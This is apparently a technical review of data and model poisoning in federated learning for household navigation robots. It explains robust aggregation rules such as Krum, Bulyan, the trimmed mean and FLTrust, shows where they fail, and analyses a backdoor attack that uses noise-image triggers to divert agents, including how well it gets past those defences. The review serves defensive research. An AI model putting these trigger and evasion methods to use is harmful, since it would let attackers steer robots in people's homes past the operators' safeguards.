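Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that studies of attacks assume too many compromised clients, often up to 25%. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, or rent or build a network of hijacked phones. The attacker would then need engineers to keep up with changes in the training software, and those engineers could earn more from bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised devices.

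Within the limits, untargeted attacks did modest damage even to plain averaging, mostly because few rounds included an attacker. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. The paper's figures for handwritten characters are inconsistent. The introduction gives accuracy losses of 2 points for data poisoning and 10 for model poisoning, but the results section gives about 5 and 2, respectively.

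Federations of robots would be much smaller. The table compares the 61 houses with the two handwriting experiments, assuming that clients have equal amounts of data and that the server picks clients at random.

| Federation | Malicious clients | Drawn per round | Rounds with at least one malicious client | Weight of one update in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 houses | 1 (1.6%) | 12 | 20% | 8.3% |
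| 61 houses | 5 (8.2%) | 12 | 68% | 8.3% |
| 3,383 digit writers | 3.3% | 30 | about 63% | 3.3% |
| 3,383 digit writers | 0.33% | 30 | about 10% | 3.3% |
| 34,000 character-writing clients | 0.1% | 50 | about 5% | 2% |
| 34,000 character-writing clients | 0.01% | 50 | about 0.5% | 2% |

One malicious house out of 61 is sixteen times the limit for data poisoning. A fleet would need at least 1,000 homes for a single attacker to stay within that limit, and at least 10,000 to stay within the limit for model poisoning.

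Shejwalkar and colleagues consider federations of 2 to 100 clients, but they assume that the clients are organisations such as banks and hospitals. They argue that model poisoning is unlikely there because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. In their tests, data poisoning was also ineffective when a small share of the organisations' customers supplied the bad data. Their argument fits NVIDIA's two training facilities and the five picking stations of FLAIROP quite well. A federation of private homes is just as small, but the owners have signed no contract with one another and no security team monitors their robots.

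The conclusion about untargeted attacks also does not carry over to backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, even though it fails to lower overall accuracy when there are no defences. A backdoor only has to change the model's behaviour in one rare situation, whereas an attack on overall accuracy has to outweigh all the honest clients' updates about common ones.

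The cost of an attack is harder to judge. A household robot would surely cost more than a $25 phone, but the attacker needs only a handful, and an owner can poison his own robot's recordings without breaking into anything. But a manufacturer with a few dozen customers knows who they are, and might notice if one person enrolled five robots.

The attacker could also infect robots that belong to other people. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider it impractical to coordinate a large number of hijacked devices, so in *XFED* they propose an attack that needs no coordination. Malware spreads through a software flaw or a corrupted update, and each infected device then manipulates its own model updates. They report that the attack, which again aims to lower accuracy in general, got past eight defences on six data sets. Robots from one manufacturer usually run the same software, so one flaw could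 expose much of a fleet, and the compromised share would not shrink as the fleet grew. But an attacker with that much access could command the infected robots directly, so a backdoor is useful mainly to someone who controls a few robots and wants to reach the rest.

As of 2023, Wan and colleagues knew of no widely reported backdoor attack on a real federated system that trains over wireless networks. No federated fleet of household robots is known to be on the market, so there is no compromise rate to measure for them.

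## How does a server filter out bad updates, and when does that fail?

The server cannot inspect the clients' data, but in ordinary federated learning it receives their updates separately and can choose how to combine them. A *robust aggregation rule* replaces the FedAvg average with a formula that limits the influence of *Byzantine* clients, which may send anything because they are malicious or faulty.

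A single client can move an average by any amount. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a rule which only forms a weighted sum of the updates cannot tolerate even one Byzantine client. Suppose five houses send values for one weight of the model. The honest houses send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker sends 5.0. The average is 1.84, which is higher than any honest value. To make the average −10, the attacker would only have to send −54.2.

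In the formulas for robust rules, $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. The operator doesn't know $f$, so they have to choose a number $\hat f$ of malicious clients to prepare for.

### Median and trimmed mean

The two simplest rules, which later papers usually trace to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), treat each weight of the model on its own. The *coordinate-wise median* sorts the clients' values for a weight and takes the middle one. The *trimmed mean* drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

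$$\text{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2\hat f}\sum_{k \in R_j} \Delta_{k,j}$$

Here $\Delta_{k,j}$ is client $k$'s update to weight $j$, and $R_j$ is the set of clients whose values remain after trimming. With $\hat f = 1$, the rule drops 0.9 and 5.0 from the example and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The median and the trimmed mean are both 1.1, close to the honest average of 1.05, and would stay at 1.1 even if the attacker sent five million instead of 5.0. Neither rule uses the number of training examples a house claims to have, so an attacker gains nothing by exaggerating it.

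Trimming works only if the attacker's value is extreme. Suppose the honest houses differ more and send 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.4, while the attacker sends 1.3. The rule now drops 0.2 and 2.4, both honest, and averages 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. The attacker's share of the average rises from one fifth to one third. The result is 1.1, close to the honest average of 1.15, so this round does little harm. But the attacker gains influence this way on every weight where its value is neither the highest nor the lowest.

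The *geometric median* applies the same idea to whole updates instead of single weights. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

$$\text{GM} = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lVert v - \Delta_k \rVert$$

### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks for the update with the closest neighbours. It gives each client a score,

$$s_k = \sum_{i \in N_k} \lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

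where $N_k$ contains the $n - \hat f - 2$ updates nearest to client $k$'s, and it uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the whole round. In the first example each house has two neighbours. The values 1.0 and 1.1 both score 0.02, 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05, and the attacker's 5.0 scores 29.65. Krum therefore returns 1.0 or 1.1.

*Multi-Krum* averages the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. With $q = 4$ it returns 1.05 here, which equals the honest average. The original version requires $f < (n-2)/2$, which allows at most four attackers among twelve houses. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a variant that counts one more neighbour and tolerates any minority of attackers.

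In the second example, the attacker sends 1.3 and Krum picks the honest update, 1.1. If he sent 1.0 instead, his update would have the lowest score, and the server would use it alone to change the shared model.

Krum has another weakness in large models, because a distance adds up differences over millions of weights. Suppose two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of ten million weights. Their squared distance is 1,000. An attacker who changes a single weight by 10, a thousand times the usual difference, adds only about 100 to that. *Bulyan* addresses this problem in two steps, which *FedGraM* (2025) describes as follows:

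1. The server runs Krum, or a similar rule, sets aside the update closest to its result, and repeats this on the remaining ones until it has set aside $n - 2\hat f$.
2. For each weight, it finds the median of the updates it has set aside and averages the $n - 4\hat f$ values closest to that median.

With twelve houses and $\hat f = 2$, eight updates survive the first step, and each weight then depends on only four values. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives slightly smaller counts for both steps. It also gives Bulyan's requirement as $n \ge 4\hat f + 3$, so with twelve houses the server can allow for at most two attackers.

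### Clipping and noise

*Norm clipping* makes no attempt to find the attacker. The server shortens every update that is longer than a limit $M$, averages the results, and may add random noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta_k\rVert}\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The last term adds an independent random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each weight. With a limit of 1, an update of length 12 shrinks to length 1. Lycklama and colleagues found that limiting update length stops model replacement but does much less against patient attackers with rare triggers.

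Enough noise can in principle guarantee *differential privacy*, which means that changing one client's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small correction. For $k$ clients the factor is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose a backdoor has a 0.1% chance of arising without an attack, and $\varepsilon = 1$. One attacker could raise that chance to at most 0.27%, but five could raise it to as much as 15%. The noise also distorts the average more in a small fleet. To hide one client's contribution, the noise in the sum of the updates must be comparable to $M$ however many clients take part, so it has about 80 times more effect on the average of updates from twelve houses than on the average from a thousand phones. Sun and colleagues used much less noise in their digit-recognition experiments than such a guarantee requires.

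*Centred clipping* limits how far each update may lie from a guess $v$ of the honest average, such as the previous round's result:

$$\text{CC} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (\Delta_k - v)\cdot\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_k - v\rVert}\Big)$$

If honest updates share a common direction, this allows a much tighter limit $\tau$ than ordinary clipping does. The operator has to choose $\tau$, and the right value depends on how much honest clients differ.

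### FLTrust: a clean data set on the server

All the rules so far compare clients with one another or with a fixed limit. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and colleagues published in 2021, compares them with an update that the server computes itself from a small clean data set:

1. The server trains the current model on its own examples, which gives a reference update $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference, with negative values set to zero: $t_k = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0))$.
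3. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust:

$$\text{FLTrust} = \frac{1}{\sum_k t_k}\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\,\Delta_k$$

If a model has two weights and the reference update is (1, 0), a house that sends (0.8, 0.6) gets a trust score of 0.8. An attacker who sends (−5, 0) gets a score of 0. If he sends (10, 0), he gets a score of 1, but the server shrinks his update to (1, 0) before using it. Because the reference doesn't come from the clients, FLTrust doesn't need most clients to be honest.

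A server that scores updates against its own examples needs suitable data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) points out that representative examples may resemble the clients' private data and so raise the privacy concern that federated learning was meant to avoid. A robot manufacturer could record its own data in test apartments, but updates from homes unlike those apartments would then tend to get low scores. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rules comparing the directions of updates have two further problems, because honest updates naturally point in different directions and attackers can imitate the honest direction. An attacker who trains mostly on ordinary recordings, with a few doctored ones mixed in, produces an update that points in a similar direction to honest ones even without trying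 to imitate them.

### What "robust" means

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that makes many of these rules comparable. A rule $F$ is *$(f, \kappa)$-robust* if its result is never far from the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ. Because the server doesn't know who is honest, this must hold for every possible set $S$ of $n - f$ clients:

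$$\big\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n) - \bar\Delta_S \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\big\lVert \Delta_i - \bar\Delta_S\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar\Delta_S$ is the average over $S$. The left side is the squared error of the rule, and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the updates in $S$. A smaller $\kappa$ means a better rule. The honest values have a variance of 0.0125 in the first example and 0.63 in the second, so the same $\kappa$ permits a squared error 50 times as large in the second.

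No rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose eleven houses send 0, one sends 1, and one of the twelve may be malicious. The rule has to return exactly 0, because the eleven zeros might be the honest updates, and their variance is zero. But the attacker might instead be one of the houses that sent 0. The honest average is then 1/11 with a variance of 10/121, and the rule's squared error is 1/121, which is one tenth of that variance and equals the bound for $n=12$ and $f=1$. Every rule that meets the definition therefore ignores the house that sent 1, even if that house is honest and sent 1 because it has the fleet's only spiral staircase.

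The table gives the upper bounds on $\kappa$ that Allouah and colleagues proved for four rules when $\hat f = f$. These bounds are for the worst case, and a rule may do much better in practice.

| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | 1 attacker in 12 | 3 attackers in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 4.84 | 9.0 |
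| Geometric median | $4\big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 4.84 | 9.0 |
| Krum | $6\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Lowest possible | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### How honest differences limit every rule

A bound on one round leads to a bound on the trained model. Allouah and colleagues considered a simplified setting in which each client sends one exact gradient per round. After $T$ rounds, the best model $\hat w$ satisfies

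$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

where $L_H$ is the average loss over the honest clients' data, $G^2$ limits how much their gradients differ, and $C$ depends on the starting point. A gradient of zero would mean that training had nothing left to improve nearby. The second term disappears with more rounds, but the first one stays.

Better rules can reduce this remaining error but cannot remove it in general. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that every algorithm has an error of at least the order of $\delta\zeta^2$ in some cases, where $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients and $\zeta^2$ measures the differences between honest ones. Suppose the best value for a certain weight is 0 in eleven houses and 1 in the twelfth. The best shared value is 1/12 if all twelve are honest,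 but 0 if the twelfth is malicious. The server receives identical updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is off by at least 1/24 in one of them.

Differences among honest updates also make malicious ones harder to detect. In the *A Little Is Enough* attack, malicious clients estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates and send $\mu - z\sigma$ for some small $z$. In the first example above, $z = 1$ gives 0.94, which is 0.11 below the honest average. In the second, it gives 0.35, which is 0.80 below the average but still inside the honest range.

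Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called *mimic*, in which the malicious clients pick one honest client and send copies of its update, giving that client far too much weight. No filter can recognise these copies as false, since they equal a real update. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and a different mix of handwritten digits on each, mimic cut Krum's accuracy to 37% and the median's to 64%, while plain averaging still reached 93%. When all clients had similar data, every rule stayed above 90%.

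Some rules fail without any attack when clients have different data. Suppose the updates from six houses raise a weight by 1 and the updates from five others lower it by 1. The average is 0.09, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise digits using 20 honest clients with different data, where some digits were much rarer than others. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. These last three models had learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred clipping matched averaging, and they recommended it for practical use.

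There are two ways around the lower limit, and both need extra assumptions. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that the error can vanish if the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, because honest updates then grow more alike as training proceeds. Large robot models might meet this condition, but not if two households want different actions for the same view and instruction. The other way is to share only part of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) let each client keep its own final layer and applied a robust rule only to the shared layers. They proved that this removes the permanent error caused by differences between clients, provided that one set of shared layers suits every client. FedVLN's partial sharing is a similar design, although its houses kept different parts of the model local.

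### Mixing updates before filtering

If a rule fails because honest updates differ, the server can reduce those differences before applying it. Karimireddy and colleagues' *bucketing* shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, and passes only the group averages to the rule. With twelve houses and $s = 2$, the rule receives six averages whose variance is about half that of the individual updates. But the attackers' share of the rule's inputs can double. One attacker corrupts one of the six averages, and three attackers may corrupt half of them, which is enough to defeat even the median. In the digit experiment without attackers, averaging in pairs raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, it raised Krum's accuracy only from 37% to 53%.

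*Nearest-neighbour mixing*, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself:

$$y_k = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in N'_k} \Delta_i$$

In the first example, all four honest houses end up with 1.05 and the attacker with 2.08, so the median and Krum both return exactly the honest average. In the second, three of the five mixed values are 0.875, so the median falls from 1.1 without mixing to 0.875, further from the honest average of 1.15.

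Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing changes a rule's $\kappa$ to at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$. When attackers are rare, this is of the same order as the lowest possible value. They tested the method on handwritten digits with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and data that differed greatly between clients. The table shows the accuracy under whichever of five attacks did the most damage. For comparison, averaging reached 98% without attackers, and random guessing gives about 10%.

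| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Theory doesn't explain this gain. For Krum with 4 attackers among 17 clients, mixing raises the proven upper bound on $\kappa$ from 8.7 to 23.8, because of the factor of 8. The accuracies are the best that each method reached at any point in training, and a server without test data could not identify that point. The table leaves out centred clipping, the rule that Karimireddy and colleagues had found most reliable.

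A rule's worst result over several attacks matters because it can do well against one attack and badly against another. The geometric median, used alone, kept 92% accuracy under *A Little Is Enough* but only 58% when attackers reversed the sign of their updates. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) provides a free software library for this kind of comparison. The library includes the main robust rules, bucketing, nearest-neighbour mixing and a set of attacks, some of which search for the strength that moves a given rule's output furthest from the average of the honest updates. For each combination of attackers and data, it reports the lowest accuracy over all the attacks the user selects.

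Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) based *PRODIGY* on the observation that cooperating attackers often send suspiciously similar updates, which Krum rewards. Their rule multiplies a score for a client's closeness to other clients by a score for variety among its $f$ nearest updates, including its own. They report that it kept working when data differed greatly between clients and other defences failed. However, the printed formula needs $f$ to be at least 2. With a single attacker ($f = 1$), each neighbourhood contains only the client's own update, so its variety is zero and every client gets a score of zero.

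### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all depend on $\hat f$. Chen and colleagues worked out what a wrong guess costs. If the operator prepares for too few attackers, the error can be arbitrarily large. If he prepares for at least as many as there are, the lowest $\kappa$ that a rule can guarantee is

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

which grows with $\hat f$ even when $f$ is zero. For twelve honest houses it is 0.09 when the operator prepares for one attacker and 0.71 when he prepares for five. Yang, Shi and Li had derived the case without attackers earlier in 2025.

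Chen and colleagues measured the effect for the trimmed mean, using CIFAR-10 photographs and 16 clients. When clients had very different data and nobody attacked, accuracy fell from 65.6% with no trimming to 48.5% with $\hat f = 4$ and 43.4% with $\hat f = 7$. When clients had similar data, it fell only from 80.2% to 77.9%. The only comparable measurement on robots is Krum's poor block-sliding result in the FLAME benchmark, also measured without attackers.

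Four real attackers ruined training whenever $\hat f$ was 3 or less, with accuracy near 10% in most runs and never above 26%. With the correct $\hat f = 4$, accuracy was 54.6% when clients' data differed greatly. This was higher than with the same settings and no attackers, probably because trimming removed the attackers' values instead of some honest ones. These attackers sent random noise, so a single untrimmed value could do great damage. An update from poisoned recordings is much less extreme, and trimming may not remove it even when $\hat f$ is correct.

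Random selection of clients makes the guess harder. With five malicious houses among FedVLN's 61 and twelve drawn per round, the chances are as follows:

| Prepared for ($\hat f$) | Rounds with more attackers than that | Values the trimmed mean drops, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6 |

To be safe in almost every round, an operator would have to drop half of the values for each weight, even though about a third of the rounds contain no attacker.

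Attackers can behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust, so the number of malicious updates can change from round to round. *EnCAgg* handles this by grouping updates instead of removing a fixed number of them. The server reduces each update to the two directions in which the clients differ most, looks for dense clusters, and keeps the cluster that matches clients it knows to be honest. A small generator then creates artificial points at the edge of this cluster so that nearby honest outliers can join it. *EnCAgg* reports better results than earlier defences on two image datasets and a news-recommendation dataset. The server needs no clean data, but it must know for certain that at least two clients are honest. A robot manufacturer could run those clients itself. The attacks in this work aim to damage the model as a whole, and a backdoor that changes only a few weights may not show in the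 two directions that the server keeps.

### Why a guarantee on average loss does not cover backdoors

The guarantees for training under these rules concern $L_H$, the average loss on the honest clients' data. Let $q$ be the share of those data that contain the trigger, and $\ell_{\max}$ the largest loss that one wrong action can cause. If a clean model and a backdoored one differ only in their response to the trigger, then

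$$\big| L_H(w_{\text{backdoor}}) - L_H(w_{\text{clean}}) \big| \;\le\; q\,\ell_{\max}$$

If one view in a million shows a striped umbrella and $\ell_{\max}$ is 10, the two losses differ by at most 0.00001. If no honest house has such an umbrella, the losses are equal, and even a rule that minimised $L_H$ perfectly could produce the backdoored model.

The bound for a single round has a similar gap. It limits the size of the error but not its direction, so the whole error may fall on the few weights that link the umbrella to "stop". In the twelve-house example, an attacker might raise one such weight by 1.00. If the other eleven houses all send exactly 0, the median is 0. In a real network, though, honest updates to that weight vary. If they are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, the median is 0 without the attacker and 0.05 with him. FedAvg would have let through 0.083, so the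 median removes less than half of the attacker's effect, and he can repeat the attack every time the server picks his house. If the honest values were spread evenly from only −0.05 to 0.05, the median would let through just 0.005.

Karimireddy and colleagues study overall accuracy and call backdoors a challenging open problem. Chen and colleagues also restrict their analysis to untargeted attacks. *ByzFL*'s worst-case score is a test accuracy, so a defence could score well and still let a backdoor through. The guarantee for FedPG-BR, a filter for agents that learn from reward, likewise concerns average reward. Finding out whether any of these rules stops a backdoor therefore requires experiments that measure the attack success rate, like those that Zhang, Di and colleagues ran on navigation agents and others have run on driving models.

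## Can poisoned homes steer a navigation robot?

In *Navigation as Attackers Wish?*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on FedVLN, in what they describe as the first study of targeted attacks on federated navigation agents. They had a few attacker-controlled houses train on doctored routes, then measured whether the shared agent went where the attacker wanted in buildings it had never seen. It usually did at single steps, and the standard robust aggregation rules did not prevent this. It is still unknown whether an attacker could lead a robot along a whole route this way.

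### How the attack changes a training step

FedVLN's agents move between fixed points in scanned buildings. At each point, the agent receives several images, or views, of its surroundings. Some views lead to a neighbouring point, and the agent either chooses one of those views or stops.

The attack, called Navigation as Wish (NAW), alters some of these steps in the malicious houses. With probability $p$ at each step, the attacker adds an image of random noise to one view, pixel by pixel. The noise image is as large as the view and stays the same throughout training. EnvDrop and CLIP-ViL, the two agents in the experiments, learn from both imitation and reward, so the attacker corrupts both:

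- In imitation learning, the correct action becomes the view with the noise, whatever the instruction was.
- In reinforcement learning, the agent receives +1 for choosing that view and −1 for any other move. Steps without noise keep their usual reward, but stopping earns 0 however close the agent is to its destination.

Let $a_t^*$ be the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $a_t'$ the move towards the noise, and $\pi_t(a)$ the probability that the agent assigns to action $a$. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the attacker added noise at that step and 0 if he did not. The imitation loss in a malicious house is then

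$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{IL}} = -\sum_t \Big[(1-z_t)\,\log \pi_t(a_t^*) + z_t\,\log \pi_t(a_t')\Big], \qquad \Pr(z_t = 1) = p$$

Suppose the instruction is "go to the kitchen", and the agent assigns 0.7 to the kitchen doorway, 0.2 to the bedroom and 0.1 to the stairs. On an ordinary step, the target is the kitchen and the loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$. If the attacker adds noise to the bedroom view and makes the bedroom the target, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$, so this step changes the weights more. The loss falls to 0.16 once the agent assigns 0.85 to the bedroom when the noise is present. Because the target on these steps doesn't depend on the instruction, the agent learns to ignore the instruction when the noise is present.

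The pseudocode that Zhang and colleagues added to the 2024 conference version uses a different reward. A step towards the noise earns +1 if it takes the agent away from its destination and −1 if it brings the agent closer. When the noise lies on the right route, this reward would penalize the move that the imitation loss encourages. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which reward produced the results.

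### The set-up

Five of the 61 training houses were malicious. The server drew twelve houses each round, so about one of them was malicious on average. Each drawn house made five passes over its data, and the malicious ones poisoned about 30% of their steps. If all houses had equal amounts of data, poisoned steps would make up about 2.5% of the federation's training steps.

The server also doubled the average update before applying it, a setting taken from FedVLN, so a single malicious update moved the model by a sixth of its own length instead of a twelfth. It doubled honest updates too, so the balance between honest and malicious updates did not change. The training curves cover about 600 rounds, in which each house took part around 118 times.

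Besides Room-to-Room (R2R), Zhang and colleagues used Room-across-Room (RxR), a larger data set with 16,522 routes. Some of its routes are not the shortest way to the destination, which Zhou and Wang say avoids a bias in the data.

### What the attack achieved

The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is how often the agent chooses the view with the noise, out of all the steps at which one view contains it. Zhang and colleagues measured it by adding noise at 10% of the steps in the validation buildings, and they measured ordinary navigation in the same buildings without noise.

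With CLIP-ViL in unseen R2R buildings, the attack success rate rose from 0.05 to 0.85, while success on ordinary routes fell only from 53.4% to 52.2%. The 0.05 is the rate at which an agent without a backdoor happens to choose the noisy view.

Zhang and colleagues compared NAW with two attacks designed for image classification. BadNets, one of the earliest backdoor attacks, puts a fixed pattern on some training images and changes their labels. For navigation, Zhang and colleagues applied it to the views and the target viewpoints. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA) splits the trigger among the malicious clients. Each cell of the table gives the success rate on ordinary routes in unseen buildings, followed by the ASR.

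| Data and agent | No attack | NAW | BadNets | DBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, EnvDrop | 46.5% / 0.05 | 46.5% / 0.68 | 42.1% / 0.89 | 44.2% / 0.57 |
| R2R, CLIP-ViL | 53.4% / 0.05 | 52.2% / 0.85 | 51.5% / 0.92 | 51.7% / 0.71 |
| RxR, EnvDrop | 33.5% / 0.08 | 33.2% / 0.66 | 31.2% / 0.82 | 32.1% / 0.55 |
| RxR, CLIP-ViL | 39.4% / 0.09 | 38.4% / 0.73 | 38.1% / 0.79 | 38.5% / 0.56 |

### Do the older attacks give themselves away?

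Zhang and colleagues argue that BadNets and DBA reduce ordinary performance so much that they fail the basic requirement of a backdoor. The table clearly supports this in only one case, where BadNets lowered EnvDrop's success rate on R2R by 4.4 percentage points. Averaged over the four rows, BadNets lowered success by 2.5 points, DBA by 1.6 and NAW by 0.6. With CLIP-ViL on RxR, NAW lowered success slightly more than DBA did.

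Most of these differences are small enough to be chance. The unseen R2R buildings come with 2,349 instructions, according to *AdvNav* (2026), a later attack study that used them, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point. Training adds more variation, and the tables give single figures with no spread over repeated runs. Without attackers, Zhou and Wang's federated EnvDrop succeeded on 51.2% of R2R routes in the buildings it had trained in, while Zhang and colleagues' version reached 55.0%. Each house made three passes over its data in one version and five in the other. The 3.8-point gap between the two versions is larger than the effect of any of the three attacks in familiar buildings, where the biggest drop was 2.8 points.

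An operator couldn't make the comparison in the table, because it requires a second fleet trained without attackers. If the shared agent succeeds on 44.2% of test routes, the operator wouldn't know that it would have reached 46.5% without the attack. An attacker might therefore prefer BadNets to NAW. With CLIP-ViL on RxR, BadNets lowered the success rate by 0.3 points more than NAW did, but its ASR was 6 points higher.

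It is also unclear which part of NAW makes it gentler, because Zhang and colleagues did not test its two halves separately. The altered reward is the most obvious difference, since both attacks alter a view and make that view the target in imitation learning.

### From single steps to a route

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could draw a new path through a building by placing triggers one after another. Suppose the path to the bedroom takes five steps and the attacker marks each of them. If the steps are independent, the chance that CLIP-ViL follows all five is

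$$0.85^5 \approx 0.44$$

Over five steps, EnvDrop's ASR of 0.68 gives only about 0.15. BadNets has a bigger advantage by this measure, since its ASR of 0.92 with CLIP-ViL on R2R would give 0.66.

The steps may well not be independent. If the trigger works every time in some buildings and fails every time in others, the robot could complete up to 85% of the marked paths. If no two failures fall on the same path, five steps with a 15% failure rate each would spoil 75% of the paths and leave 25%. An ASR of 0.85 is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 25% to 85%.

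The experiment does little to narrow the range, because it rarely presented the noise twice on one route. With noise at 10% of steps, only about 11% of six-step routes would contain it more than once. Following several triggers in a row may also be harder than following one, because after the first wrong turn the agent's surroundings no longer match the instruction and its record of past moves looks unusual. However, malicious houses poisoned 30% of their steps, so the agent did meet sequences with several triggers in training.

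To bring a robot to the bedroom and keep it there, the attacker would also need to make it stop, which NAW does not train it to do. One diverted step is enough for other purposes, for instance if the noise marks the top of a staircase. But one such step may not keep the robot from its goal. Reinforcement learning trains these agents partly to recover from their own mistakes, so the robot might turn round and go to the kitchen. The ordinary success rate on routes with the noise would show how often this happens, but Zhang and colleagues measured it only on clean routes.

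### The standard defences

The next table gives the ASR in unseen buildings when the server replaces FedAvg with a robust rule. The last column converts the R2R result for CLIP-ViL into the chance that the agent follows five marked steps, assuming the steps are independent. Zhang and colleagues tested the median and Multi-Krum only on R2R.

| Rule | R2R, EnvDrop | R2R, CLIP-ViL | RxR, EnvDrop | RxR, CLIP-ViL | Five steps (R2R, CLIP-ViL) |
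|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Median | 0.72 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.75 | 0.96 | – | – | 0.82 |
| Bulyan | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| FLTrust | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the ASR was higher with the defence than with plain averaging. The exception was the trimmed mean with CLIP-ViL on R2R, which lowered the ASR by 0.01. If each route takes six decisions, the test includes about 1,400 steps with noise, and the standard error is about 0.01. The results for the median and trimmed mean with CLIP-ViL on R2R could therefore be due to chance. The increases under Multi-Krum, Bulyan and FLTrust are too large to come from the choice of test steps, though some doubt remains because each setting was trained only once.

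Some of the rules lowered success even without attackers. FLTrust, which scores updates against the server's own clean data, reduced CLIP-ViL's success from 53.4% to 42.1% on R2R and from 39.4% to 21.3% on RxR. The trimmed mean reduced it less, to 50.5% and 34.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that Multi-Krum and Bulyan matched FedAvg when nobody attacked, which is surprising because both rules discard honest updates.

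FLTrust did help against DBA, lowering the ASR from 0.57 to 0.37 for EnvDrop on R2R. But the agent then completed only 37.2% of ordinary routes, compared with 44.2% under FedAvg. Bulyan barely changed the result of DBA, and both rules again slightly raised the ASR of BadNets.

### Why a defence can make the attack stronger

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for Bulyan to mistaken exclusions. If the rule discards updates from honest houses and keeps the malicious one, the malicious update has more weight among those that remain. For example, if a filter keeps eight of twelve equally weighted updates, including the malicious one, that update's share rises from 8.3% to 12.5%.

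Mistakes at random would not be enough, however. A filter that kept eight houses by lot would drop the malicious one in a third of the rounds, and its average share would be

$$\frac{8}{12}\cdot\frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{12}$$

which is the same as under FedAvg. For the malicious share to grow, the filter must keep malicious houses more often than honest ones.

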